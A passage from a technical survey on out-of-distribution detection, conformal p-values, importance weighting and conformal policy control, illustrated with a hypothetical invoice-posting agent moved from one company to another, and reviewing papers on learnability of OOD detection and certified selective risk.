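| SSB-hard | near | 33.1% | 92.7% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | none | 65.0% | 84.2% |

Some of the older datasets contain objects from the known classes, which inflates their miss rates, but the rates still vary widely between datasets. If 100 of 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a detector at this threshold stops about 45 familiar inputs and lets through 6 of the unfamiliar ones if they resemble OpenImage-O, or 65 if they resemble Fi-ImageNet-1k.

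The table's results are also optimistic, because they come from the best detector for each dataset, chosen after the test. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained with a different recipe. No detector was best in every case. The interaction between detector and training recipe explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either one alone. Detection tended to improve with accuracy up to the level of the standard recipe, then got slightly worse as accuracy rose further.

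Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, found that training a detector on unfamiliar examples loses most of its benefit when later unfamiliar inputs come from a new source. With CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as the familiar data, a linear detector trained on half of an unfamiliar dataset reached an average AUROC of 94.5% on the other half. When they trained it on the other unfamiliar datasets instead, it reached 74.7%, below the 80.8% of a score that used no unfamiliar data. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation dataset did no such harm. If Company A trained a detector on one new supplier's invoices and tested it on more invoices from that supplier, the result would be falsely reassuring about how well it detects invoices from other new suppliers.

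### What a conformal test guarantees

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, attach a finite-sample guarantee to any of these scores. Company A sets aside $n$ familiar calls that played no part in building the detector and scores them. The p-value of a new call $x$ is

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s(x_i)\le s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

If 4 of 499 calls score as low as the new one, its p-value is 5/500, or 1%. When the new call is exchangeable with the old ones, it is equally likely to take any rank, so

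$$\Pr[p(X)\le t]\le t.$$

Flagging every call with a p-value of at most 1% therefore stops at most 1% of familiar calls on average, and it doesn't require labeling any calls as right or wrong. With fewer than 99 calibration calls, every p-value is above 1%, so the detector flags nothing.

This bound again holds only on average over calibration sets, so Bates and colleagues also construct larger p-values. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration set, these satisfy the bound for every $t$ at once.

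Company B might want to pool many p-values to test whether its calls as a whole look different. Fisher's method does this by adding their logarithms, but it assumes the p-values are independent. They aren't, because they all depend on the same calibration set, which can push them in the same direction. Bates and colleagues prove that, with three test inputs for every calibration input, Fisher's method at a nominal 5% level gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time in large samples. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of familiar inputs among those flagged, remains valid.

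The conformal bound limits how much coverage Company A loses on familiar calls, but it doesn't limit how many unfamiliar inputs the test misses, so it doesn't limit errors at Company B. The bound holds even if the scores are random numbers, in which case a 1% test flags about 1% of unfamiliar inputs and misses about 99%. Even a good detector accepts some region of inputs, and it raises no alarms on a new source whose inputs all fall in that region.

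### When detection is learnable

A better learning algorithm might seem able to bound the misses too. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when any algorithm can approach the best possible detector after seeing only familiar examples. A domain, in their terms, pairs a familiar distribution with an unfamiliar one. In use, an unknown share $\alpha$ of inputs comes from the unfamiliar distribution, so the risk of a rule $h$ is

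$$R_\alpha(h)=(1-\alpha)R_{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha R_{\text{out}}(h).$$

$R_{\text{in}}$ covers wrong labels and needless rejections of familiar inputs, and $R_{\text{out}}$ covers unfamiliar inputs that the rule accepts. Detection is learnable over a set of domains, with rules from a class $H$, if one algorithm $\mathcal A$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_\alpha(\mathcal A(S))-\inf_{h\in H}R_\alpha(h)\Big]\le\varepsilon(n),\qquad \varepsilon(n)\to0,$$

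for every domain in the set and every $\alpha$, where $S$ is a sample of $n$ labelled familiar examples.

This is impossible when the distributions overlap, meaning that some inputs can come from either one. Suppose $H$ contains one rule that is perfect on familiar inputs and another that rejects every unfamiliar one. A good rule must accept the shared inputs when $\alpha$ is near 0 and reject them when $\alpha$ is near 1. The sample contains only familiar examples, so the algorithm can't use it to tell which case applies. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is not learnable over all domains unless every rule in $H$ rejects exactly the same inputs.

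They also prove an impossibility theorem for domains without overlap. It assumes that each input is rejected by at least one rule in $H$, that at least one rule accepts infinitely many inputs, and that $H$ has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way, and it is usually finite for neural networks of a fixed size.

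Suppose one rule accepts all of $m$ inputs, and some non-empty subset of them is familiar. Any of the others could be the unfamiliar input met in use, so with enough data the algorithm must return a rule that accepts the subset and rejects the rest. Since this holds for every non-empty subset, $H$ must contain a rule for each one, however large $m$ is, which is impossible if $H$ has finite VC dimension.

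Detection becomes learnable under stronger conditions, such as when the number of possible inputs is finite and the class of rules contains nearly every accept-or-reject rule. Another condition applies when there are finitely many possible familiar distributions and the features are bounded. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is then learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, a single rule is nearly optimal both on it and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it, which is a substantial assumption about unseen inputs.

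*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability from uniform to non-uniform. In uniform learnability, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy is fixed in advance for all domains. In non-uniform learnability, that number may depend on the unknown distribution, but the algorithm must still stop and return a good detector.

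| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar regions do not overlap | no | no |
| A gap wider than $\tau$ separates them | yes | if the familiar region has bounded size |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth | yes | if the familiar region has bounded size |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex | no | no |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex and has a density | yes | no |

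The detector for the second row accepts an input only if it lies within $\tau$ of a familiar example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, because the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is wider than $\tau$. Adding examples only reduces the number of familiar inputs it rejects, and the algorithm can measure that number on fresh familiar data and stop when it is low enough. Like El-Yaniv and Wiener's zero-error learner, the detector has lower coverage when data is scarce but never misses an unfamiliar input. The result also gives a proof for nearest-neighbour detection, provided the operator knows $\tau$, but nobody can verify $\tau$ against inputs that have yet to arrive.

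### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not be a detector of errors. The invoice agent can meet all four combinations.

| | The agent's call is right | The agent's call is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | It posts a regular supplier's monthly invoice to the usual account. | It books a software licence as an expense, as at Company A, but Company B treats licences as assets. |
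| **Unfamiliar input** | It reads a new supplier's layout correctly and posts the right amount. | It books the import duty on its first customs invoice as the cost of goods. |

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can at best separate inputs that resemble the training data from those that don't, whereas a bound on selective risk concerns how often the system is wrong when it doesn't abstain. The licence error comes from a concept shift, a change in which answer is correct for a given input, and no score computed from the document can reveal such a change.

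Krumpl and colleagues measured how much a detector's performance can differ between recognising unfamiliar images and finding classification errors. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers of the network, separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of about 90%, whether or not the classifier had labelled the familiar ones correctly. However, it scored 50.0%, which is chance, at separating correct from incorrect labels on familiar images. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) scored 84.8% on that task. It scored 90.7% at separating unfamiliar images from correctly labelled familiar ones, but only 67.7% when the familiar ones were mislabelled. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) also cites studies in which methods tuned for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection generally did worse at finding errors.

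The two properties sometimes go together. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, found that detectors were better at separating unfamiliar materials from familiar ones in settings where unfamiliarity increased prediction error more.

One practical response is to use two scores. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept an answer only if the input passes a familiarity threshold and the answer passes a confidence threshold. They count accepting either an unfamiliar input or a wrong label as an error. Using two scores instead of one helped considerably on far shifts but only marginally on near ones.

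### The "wrong questions" argument

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the broadest criticism of OOD detection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that better formulas cannot fix OOD scores, because training a classifier on familiar classes does not require it to learn anything beyond what separates those classes. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs. Dogs share the features that distinguish cats from vehicles, and Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

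To estimate how much of the failure is unavoidable, they trained a linear "oracle" classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. They treated the oracle's error as irreducible for any score computed from those features. On a difficult set of unfamiliar images that resemble the familiar ones, this error was above 5% even for the largest network, which was trained on internet-scale data.

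Other errors arise because the detector uses all the features, with no information about which ones help identify unfamiliar inputs. Keeping only the directions in feature space that best distinguished a given unfamiliar dataset from the training data raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one dataset made detection worse on others, which fits Lee and Kang's finding about trained detectors.

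Scores based on logits measure doubt about which known label is right. A photograph of several objects is familiar but has several valid labels, and these scores separated such photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 60%. The classifiers were also as confident on striped textures, which belong to no known class, as on familiar images. The problem also occurs in text. For a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, at least 92% of inputs from two other datasets passed the 95% threshold.

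Density models don't depend on known labels, but Li and colleagues show that a more accurate density model can be a worse detector. Suppose familiar inputs are normally distributed around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring inputs by the exact familiar density ranks 2 and −2 as equally strange and gives an AUROC of 86%. A very inaccurate model centred far to the left ranks larger numbers as stranger and gives an AUROC of 92%. Good detection depends on the ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar one, and familiar data can only be used to estimate the familiar density.

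Some of these failures matter less than others for a system that abstains. Rejecting a familiar photograph that has several valid labels reduces coverage slightly, and the classifier might well have labelled it wrongly. But when the classifier is confident about a striped texture, the system accepts an error, so this part of the criticism applies fully to abstention.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), the only direct response to this criticism, presents itself as complementary to it. It found that one widely used near-OOD benchmark included a training class in its "unfamiliar" set. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%, so some reported failures come from faulty tests.

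Rozumnyi and colleagues offer a stronger reply, with experiments that weaken the claim that unfamiliar inputs are indistinguishable. They tested models that compare images with written labels. When they supplied the true names of the unfamiliar objects, the best model let through only 6.0% of their difficult images. With names that a language model had guessed as likely near misses, it let through 51.3%. The models' features could therefore separate most of the images, but the detector needed the true names to do so. This result does not extend to every field. In three of the five materials tasks in *MOOD*, a linear classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar examples did no better than chance. A developer with some unfamiliar invoices could run the same test on the agent's features before relying on any detector.

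### Confidence and distance at a certified risk

If unfamiliarity and error are different properties, adding a distance score to a confidence score might improve a certified threshold or only add noise. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tests this on CIFAR-10 with a network that classified 92.9% of test images correctly. The distance score measures how far an image's features lie from the average for the predicted class. The combined score is a logistic regression on MSP, distance and entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. Each threshold had to pass the binomial bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv use, with a 5% target for selective risk and 95% confidence over all 315 rules compared.

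| Score | AUROC for finding errors | Coverage, 250 labels | Coverage, 500 labels | Coverage, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 92.3% | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 92.3% | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Distance | 82.2% | not certified | not certified | 62.0% |
| MSP, entropy and distance | 88.1% | not certified | 67.7% | 80.6% |

The failures at 250 labels are due to the correction for 315 rules. To certify a 5% risk, a rule must accept at least 171 calibration images if none of them is wrong, and more if any are. A score that places a few errors among its highest-ranked images cannot meet this requirement with only 250 labels.

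The study shows that blending a familiarity signal into the confidence score can reduce certified coverage on familiar inputs. Despite its name, it tested no distribution shift, and it used one training run and a deliberately simple distance, so it doesn't show that distance is useless on unfamiliar inputs.

Setting separate thresholds for familiarity and confidence avoids blending the two scores but can increase the number of rules to test. With 21 thresholds for one score, certifying a 5% risk takes at least 118 error-free accepted cases. With 21 for each score, there are 441 pairs to test, and the minimum rises to 178. Company A can avoid this increase by first fixing the familiarity threshold on separate, unlabelled calls, then using its labelled calls only to certify the confidence threshold. The resulting bound still covers only calls like those at Company A.

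### Familiar actions in an unfamiliar order

An agent's run can be unusual even when every call in it is ordinary. At Company A, the agent normally checks the delivery record, posts the entry and then schedules the payment. A run that schedules the payment first contains the same three calls, so a detector that scores each call separately flags none of them.

The detector therefore has to score each action $a_t$ in light of the earlier ones. A density model for sequences does this through

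$$\log p(a_1,\dots,a_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

The early payment has a low probability at its own step, but it can go unnoticed in the run's total log-probability. Suppose the log-probabilities of ordinary steps vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The total over 50 steps then has a standard deviation of about 7. Replacing a step of probability 50% with one of probability 0.1% lowers the total by 6.2, which is within normal variation. The early payment would show up in the lowest single-step score, but 50 steps give 50 chances of a false alarm. Company A can account for this by computing one conformal p-value per run from the run's lowest score. Each calibration case is then a whole run, but it needs no label, so Company A can use every recorded run from normal operation.

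A low probability doesn't mean the order of the steps is wrong. For example, Company B may pay some suppliers before delivery.

A detector cannot treat every new sequence of tool calls as suspicious. With 20 tools, there are 8,000 possible sequences of three calls and 3.2 million of five, so almost every exact sequence of 50 calls is new. The detector has to compress the history into features that ignore most differences, and these features may omit the difference that matters. If a model is trained on data from Company A, which always checks deliveries before posting, it can predict a payment from the posting alone, and its features need not record whether the check took place. A payment at Company B that follows a posting without a delivery check can then look ordinary to the detector.

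## Correcting for a shift that can be measured or bounded

A detector can show that the calls at Company B look unfamiliar, but it doesn't give their error rate. Sometimes that rate can be estimated from Company A's labels. In the double-tax example, tax-inclusive invoices, the only ones the agent gets wrong, make up 0.2% of accepted calls at Company A and 30% at Company B. If Company B knows both shares, it can count each labeled tax-inclusive call from Company A 0.30/0.002 = 150 times and every other labeled call 0.70/0.998 ≈ 0.7 times. This raises the estimated error rate from 0.2% to 30%, the correct rate for Company B, without anyone labeling calls there.

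### Importance weighting

This recounting is a case of importance weighting. Write $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ for the probability of input $x$ at the old and new company, and $\ell(x)$ for the average loss on that input. In a covariate shift $\ell(x)$ is the same at both, so

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell(X)]=\sum_x q(x)\,\ell(x)=\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x)=\mathbb{E}_p[w(X)\,\ell(X)],\qquad w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

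The right-hand side is an average over Company A's inputs, so we can estimate it from Company A's labelled calls. Because we divide by $p(x)$, every input that can occur at Company B must have had some chance of occurring at Company A (the support condition). Customs invoices fail this condition because Company A never received them.

Large weights also waste data. A common rule of thumb puts the effective number of samples at

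$$\hat n=\frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

In the tax example, weighting reduces the effective sample size of 10,000 marked calls to about 220, and that of 300 calls to less than seven. A sample of 300 may also contain no tax-inclusive invoices, and the weighted error estimate is then zero.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, combined these weights with the conformal guarantee. Suppose someone sees the $n$ labelled cases and the new case in one unordered pile. Without a shift, each is equally likely to be the new one. With a shift, the probability of the pile with case $i$ as the new one is $q(x_i)$ times the product of $p(x_j)$ over the others, which equals the product of all the $p(x_j)$ times $w(x_i)$. The chance that case $i$ is the new one is therefore

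$$\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n+1}w(x_j)}.$$

The method gives each labelled score this share instead of $1/(n+1)$, and sets the cutoff where the shares add up to $1-\alpha$. The new case's score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. At Company B, the resulting sets contain the correct answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$, averaged over calibration sets. A system that acts only when its set contains a single answer therefore has an accepted-error rate of at most $\alpha$ there.

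The infinite score protects against the unlucky sample of 300. A tax-inclusive invoice has a share of 150/360, or 42%, which exceeds $\alpha=10\%$. The cutoff therefore becomes infinite, the set contains every possible answer, and the system abstains. An ordinary invoice has a share of only 0.3%, so the system can still act on it.

In a larger sample of 10,000 marked calls, about 20 are tax-inclusive errors, and together they account for 30% of the total weight. The agent's confidence is the same on both layouts, so a 10% error target now forces it to abstain on both. Weighting corrects the error estimate but does not help the confidence score separate good calls from bad ones.

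The ratio $w$ is rarely known, but it can be estimated from unlabelled inputs. Tibshirani and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which distribution an input came from. If it assigns probability $\hat c(x)$ to the new distribution, the odds $\hat c(x)/(1-\hat c(x))$ estimate $w(x)$ up to a constant, which cancels in the shares. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise with five input variables, using 5,000 random splits, an artificial shift and a 90% target. Set coverage was 82.2% with ordinary conformal prediction, 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with the estimated weights.

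That is encouraging, but the theorem covers only true weights, and the test was easy. It had five variables, and one of the two classifiers assumed exactly the kind of shift that the experiment created. The other classifier, a random forest, sometimes gave a probability of 100% that an input was new, which made the weight infinite, so the experimenters limited its probabilities to between 1% and 99%.

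This certainty would be normal for the invoice agent. Every call at Company B mentions different suppliers and a different accounting system, so a good classifier could separate the companies perfectly, leaving no overlap to reweight. One remedy is to weight by a coarse summary such as invoice layout. This corrects the average error rate if, within each layout, the agent errs equally often at both companies. Checking that condition requires labels from Company B.

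Under *label shift*, some correct answers become more or less common, but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same. Conformal prediction has a weighted version for this case, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* credits to Podkopaev and Ramdas.

### Bounding the loss when the ratio is unknown

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, ask how much set coverage a shift can destroy when nobody knows its form. The user fixes a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each labelled case before seeing the data, with higher weights for cases that seem more relevant. The guarantee is

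$$\text{set coverage}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(R(Z),R(Z^i)\big),\qquad \tilde w_i=\frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}.$$

$R(Z)$ is the list of scores, and $R(Z^i)$ is the same list after the new case and case $i$ trade places. The total-variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the cases are independent, $d_{\mathrm{TV}}(R(Z), R(Z^i))$ is at most $2d_i-d_i^2$, where $d_i$ is the total-variation distance between the distributions of case $i$ and the new case.

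The bound is most useful for slow drift. Suppose the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 per case, and each step back in time multiplies the weight by 0.99. The lost coverage is then at most $2\times0.0001/(1-0.99)$, or 2 percentage points. On two and a half years of Australian electricity data with a 90% target, this weighting raised set coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%, but the method received the correct answer after every prediction.

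An abrupt change is harder to correct for. If $k$ labelled cases have arrived since the change, the same weights limit the loss to $0.99^k$, so it takes about 300 new labels to bring the limit below 5 points. With labels from Company A only, every case is equally far from Company B, so weighting some more heavily than others does not help. In the tax example the distance is 0.298, and the bound on the loss is 51 points. A direct argument gives a bound of 30 points, since only the new case comes from a different distribution. Setting all weights to zero removes the loss, but then every prediction set contains every possible answer.

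Usually nobody knows these distances, because they involve the scores of correct answers, and calculating them requires labels from the new company. Even for inputs alone, two finite samples can look alike while the distributions differ in rare cases, and no invoice at Company B appears word for word at Company A. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that if the new distribution bears no resemblance to the old one, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions. A loss of a few points also matters more when the target is strict. With a 1% target, a 5-point loss allows a 6% miss rate, six times what was intended.

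### Shift that the agent causes

The ratio can be known exactly for one kind of shift, the replacement of an agent's policy. Developers can compute how likely the old and new policies are to take each action, because both are their own programs. Here the "input" is a situation together with an action, and the loss from a given action in a given situation stays the same.

But the new policy usually depends on the labelled data. If developers retrain the invoice agent on the calls that accountants marked, for example, different marks would produce a different agent. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) contrasts this *feedback covariate shift* with the standard kind, in which the new distribution is fixed in advance. The guarantee from the usual weights relies on the new distribution being independent of the old data, so it no longer holds.

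*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives a control-theory example in which adding a safety margin can make a system unsafe. A simple system stays safe in every calibration run. The designer uses those runs to calculate a margin for errors in the system's model, then builds it into a new controller. But the true system responds to control in the opposite direction from the model, so the extra correction can push it out of the safe region. The paper proposes recalibrating on complete runs under each new policy and limiting how much the model error may grow between updates.

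### Conformal Policy Control

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the known ratio to set how far a new policy may depart from an old one. The procedure starts with a safe policy $\pi_0$, whose average loss is at most $\alpha$, and a new policy $\pi_t$ that performs better but may be unsafe.

1. Run the safe policy and record each situation, action and loss.
2. Combine the two policies by capping the new one at $\beta$ times the safe one, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one:

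$$\pi_t^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\ \propto\ \min\big(\pi_t(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big).$$

3. Starting from the smallest $\beta$, reweight the recorded losses to estimate the average loss of the capped policy. Add the largest possible loss for the next action, multiplied by the largest share of weight it could have.
4. Raise $\beta$ until this estimate first exceeds $\alpha$, and keep the last value that passed.
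5. Draw actions from the capped policy by rejection sampling. Propose an action from $\pi_0$, and keep it with probability $\min(1,\pi_t/(\beta\pi_0))$. Otherwise discard it and propose again.

Suppose the safe invoice policy posts 10% of entries and sends the rest to an accountant, while the new policy posts 90%. With $\beta=1$, both actions are capped at 0.1, so after rescaling the agent posts half the entries. Rejection sampling gives the same result. Of 100 proposals from the safe policy, it keeps all 10 postings and about 10 of the 90 referrals. If a tenth of postings are wrong and referrals never count as errors, the accepted-error rate, meaning the share of all entries posted wrongly, is 1% for the safe policy, 5% for the capped one and 9% for the new one. The method bounds the accepted-error rate, averaged over all situations. Selective risk, the share of postings that are wrong,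 is 10% for all three policies.

The order of the search matters. Developers who estimated the risk of many policies and picked the boldest that looked safe would tend to pick one whose risk the data happened to understate. Searching upward and stopping at the first failure limits this bias, and the theorem accounts for what remains:

$$\mathbb{E}[L_t]\ \le\ \alpha+\max(\alpha,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon.$$

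Here $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\varepsilon$ measures the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration case replaces another. With $\alpha=20\%$, $B=1$ and $\varepsilon=5\%$, the bound is 24%. The theorem also requires exact weights, which involve every ordering of the data. For 20 past actions and one new one, there are about $5\times10^{19}$ orderings, so the experiments use an approximation that treats the past policies as a single mixture.

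Prinster and colleagues tested the method in three settings:

- **Choosing training data.** On three tabular datasets, it kept constraint violations at the 20% target while the model's prediction error fell. Sometimes the error fell further than without the constraint.
- **Designing sequences.** A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, imitating the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the feasibility rules. Control with targets above 60% slightly improved the best designs, probably because it wasted fewer trials.
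- **Searching for an optimum under unknown constraints.** It stayed well below a 40% violation target at three settings of the search method. The uncontrolled search exceeded the target at all three.

These targets are far looser than a company would accept for payments, and stricter targets would need more data or a more cautious policy.

The method's assumptions fit a software update better than a move to a new company. The method needs a stationary environment, in which situations keep arriving from the same distribution, but moving to Company B changes that distribution. It also needs a baseline policy with an acceptable risk under those conditions. The baseline must take each relevant action some of the time, so an agent that refers everything to an accountant is safe but provides no evidence about posting. Someone must observe the losses. The developers must also be able to compute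 action probabilities, which is difficult when a language model writes hidden reasoning before each call, because many chains of reasoning can lead to the same call.

### From average risk to high probability

Conformal Policy Control limits risk only on average over calibration sets. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim for a chance below $\delta$ of choosing a policy with risk above $\alpha$.

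The method first approximates the weights over all orderings with a fast matrix calculation. It then estimates how far the data might understate the risk of any candidate policy. It multiplies each case's contribution to the risk estimate by a random number, records the largest resulting error across all the candidates, and repeats with new random numbers. The $1-\delta$ quantile of these errors is the safety margin. A policy qualifies only if its estimated risk plus the margin is at most $\alpha$. If none qualifies, the system uses a known safe policy.

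The two kinds of guarantee gave different results in a test on medical question answering with 1,000 random splits and no shift. Unlike the calibration rule from the earlier work, the new method reliably kept risk below the target in individual splits. It was also less cautious than Learn then Test. In another test, a language model could refuse safety questions, and the selective-risk target was at most 10% errors among those it answered, with $\delta=20\%$. The method met this target empirically, but the test used a sequence of models fixed in advance, so it contained no feedback covariate shift.

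The stronger guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds, so it offers no finite-sample protection in the first weeks of deployment, when labels are scarcest. It still requires observed losses, a safe fallback and situations drawn independently from one distribution, and every action must keep a minimum probability of being chosen.

### Fifty small changes

Both methods treat each action as a response to a situation that the agent did not influence. In an invoice run, the situation at call 30 depends on the previous 29 calls, so the correct weight for a run multiplies the ratios of all its steps:

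$$W=\prod_{t=1}^{50}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid h_t)},$$

where $h_t$ is everything the agent has seen before call $t$. If each ratio is at most 1.2, their product can reach $1.2^{50}\approx9{,}100$.

The effective sample size depends on how much the ratios vary. In a mild case, each ratio is 1.2 or 0.8 with equal probability under the old policy. In the worst case, it is 1.2 with probability 5/6 and 0 otherwise, because a sixth of the time the old policy takes an action the new one never takes. The table shows the effective sample size for 500 labelled runs, calculated as 500 divided by the average squared weight, assuming the ratios at different steps are independent.

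| Calls per run | Effective runs, mild case | Effective runs, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 481 | 417 |
| 10 | 338 | 81 |
| 50 | 70 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 10 | less than 0.0001 |

In the worst case, only one old run in 9,100 consists entirely of actions the new policy might take, so Company A's 500 runs would probably include no such run. To keep the weight of a 50-call run below 10, each step's ratio would have to stay below about 1.047.

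Developers could instead cap the ratio for the whole run, but rejection sampling would then have to generate complete runs and discard some of them. That works in a simulator, but not once a run has sent a payment. Developers could reject individual calls before they execute, but capping the ratio for each call allows the weights to multiply across calls.

The product formula also assumes that the environment responds to each action as before, so the probabilities of its responses cancel. If the dynamics shift too, as with the "post" call at Company B, the weight must include another 50 ratios for the environment's responses, and the probabilities in those ratios are unknown.

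### Preparing for the worst shift within a stated distance

A developer can state a shift's maximum size rather than estimate the shift, then choose the policy with the best worst case within that limit. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *Policy Learning with Abstention* that this can amount to rewarding abstention. They study a single choice between two treatments, using past records of patients' characteristics, treatments and outcomes. Abstaining earns the average outcome of the two treatments plus a small bonus $p$.

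The algorithm uses half the data to find the policy with the best estimated outcome and collect others that are nearly as good. It modifies each of these others to abstain wherever it disagrees with the best policy, then uses the other half of the data to select the best modified policy. When the treatment probabilities are known, the shortfall from the best non-abstaining policy shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/(pn)$ for $n$ records, rather than the usual $1/\sqrt n$. This comparison counts the bonus as part of the abstaining policy's reward.

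The link to shift comes from treating abstention as a coin flip between the treatments. Suppose the outcomes for any type of patient may change by up to $\rho$ in Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which outcomes must move to turn one distribution into the other. The worst change lowers the value of a definite choice by $\rho$, but it lowers the value of a coin flip by only $\rho/2$, because each treatment counts half the time. Therefore

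$$\min_{\text{shifts up to }\rho}V(\pi)=V^{(\rho/2)}(\pi)-\rho,$$

where $V^{(\rho/2)}$ is the policy's value when abstention earns a bonus of $\rho/2$. Maximizing the worst case is the same as maximizing the ordinary value with that bonus.

For example, suppose one treatment succeeds 70% of the time and the other 62%. If outcomes may worsen by 5 points, the better treatment still guarantees a 65% success rate, while choosing by coin flip guarantees 63.5%. If they may worsen by 10 points, the guarantees are 60% and 61%, so the coin flip has the higher guarantee. The rule is to commit to the better treatment only when its advantage exceeds the possible shift.

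This handles a change in outcomes for given inputs, which importance weighting can't correct. But the developer must supply $\rho$, and can't use unlabelled inputs from Company B to estimate how much outcomes have changed there. Choosing at random between posting and not posting is also a poor substitute for stopping.

Sawarni and colleagues offer a more practical fallback: an established baseline policy decides whenever the learned policy abstains. The combined policy replaces the baseline only if it passes a test on held-out data. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, this test kept the rate of false approvals at or below its 5% limit. The simulations involved no distribution shift, and the theory covers only a single choice between two options.

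## Abstaining under arbitrary shift by using unlabelled test inputs

The corrections in the last section need either the ratio between the old and new input distributions or a limit on how far outcomes can shift. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves that a learner can keep errors on accepted inputs rare without either, on any new distribution, even one designed by an adversary to cause mistakes. The learner must be free to abstain, and it must see unlabelled inputs from the new distribution before deciding where to abstain. The proof assumes that one fixed rule determines the correct answers under both distributions, and that this rule belongs to a known class of limited complexity.

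### Intervals on a line

In this example, an invoice needs a second signature when its amount lies between two limits that the learner doesn't know. Company A supplies 1,000 amounts, each marked yes or no. Every candidate rule is an interval of amounts, with yes inside and no outside.

If some of the marks are yes, the only uncertain amounts are those between the outermost yes and the nearest no on each side. Abstaining in those two gaps rules out every error, whatever Company B's invoices look like. Few of Company A's future amounts will fall in the gaps, so the learner will rarely abstain there. A learner that had to answer every time would have no guarantee against errors at Company B, since all of Company B's amounts might lie in one of the gaps.

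Suppose all 1,000 marks are no. The whole interval could then lie in any gap between neighbouring amounts, so a learner that must make no errors has to abstain on every new amount. Answering no everywhere is almost always right at Company A, but an adversary who finds one amount that needs a signature, say €412.50, can submit it repeatedly until that answer is wrong on nearly all of Company B's inputs. An abstention rule fixed in advance cannot prevent this unless it abstains almost everywhere, because the adversary can repeat any single error the rule accepts.

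The learner can detect the repetition from unlabelled inputs. Suppose it sees 1,000 amounts from Company B and abstains in every gap that contains more than ten of them. The true interval contains none of Company A's amounts, so it lies inside a single gap. If that gap holds more than ten of the new amounts, the learner abstains there and makes no errors; otherwise it makes at most ten errors, or 1%. If nothing has changed between the companies, a given gap has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of holding more than ten new amounts, so the learner abstains on few of them.

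### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues call the general problem PQ learning, with $P$ for the old distribution and $Q$ for the new one. The learner receives $n$ labelled inputs from $P$ and $n$ unlabelled inputs from $Q$. It returns a predictor $f$ and a selection function $g$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over both samples,

$$\Pr_{X\sim P}[g(X)=0]\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Pr_{X\sim Q}[f(X)\ne Y\text{ and }g(X)=1]\le\varepsilon.$$

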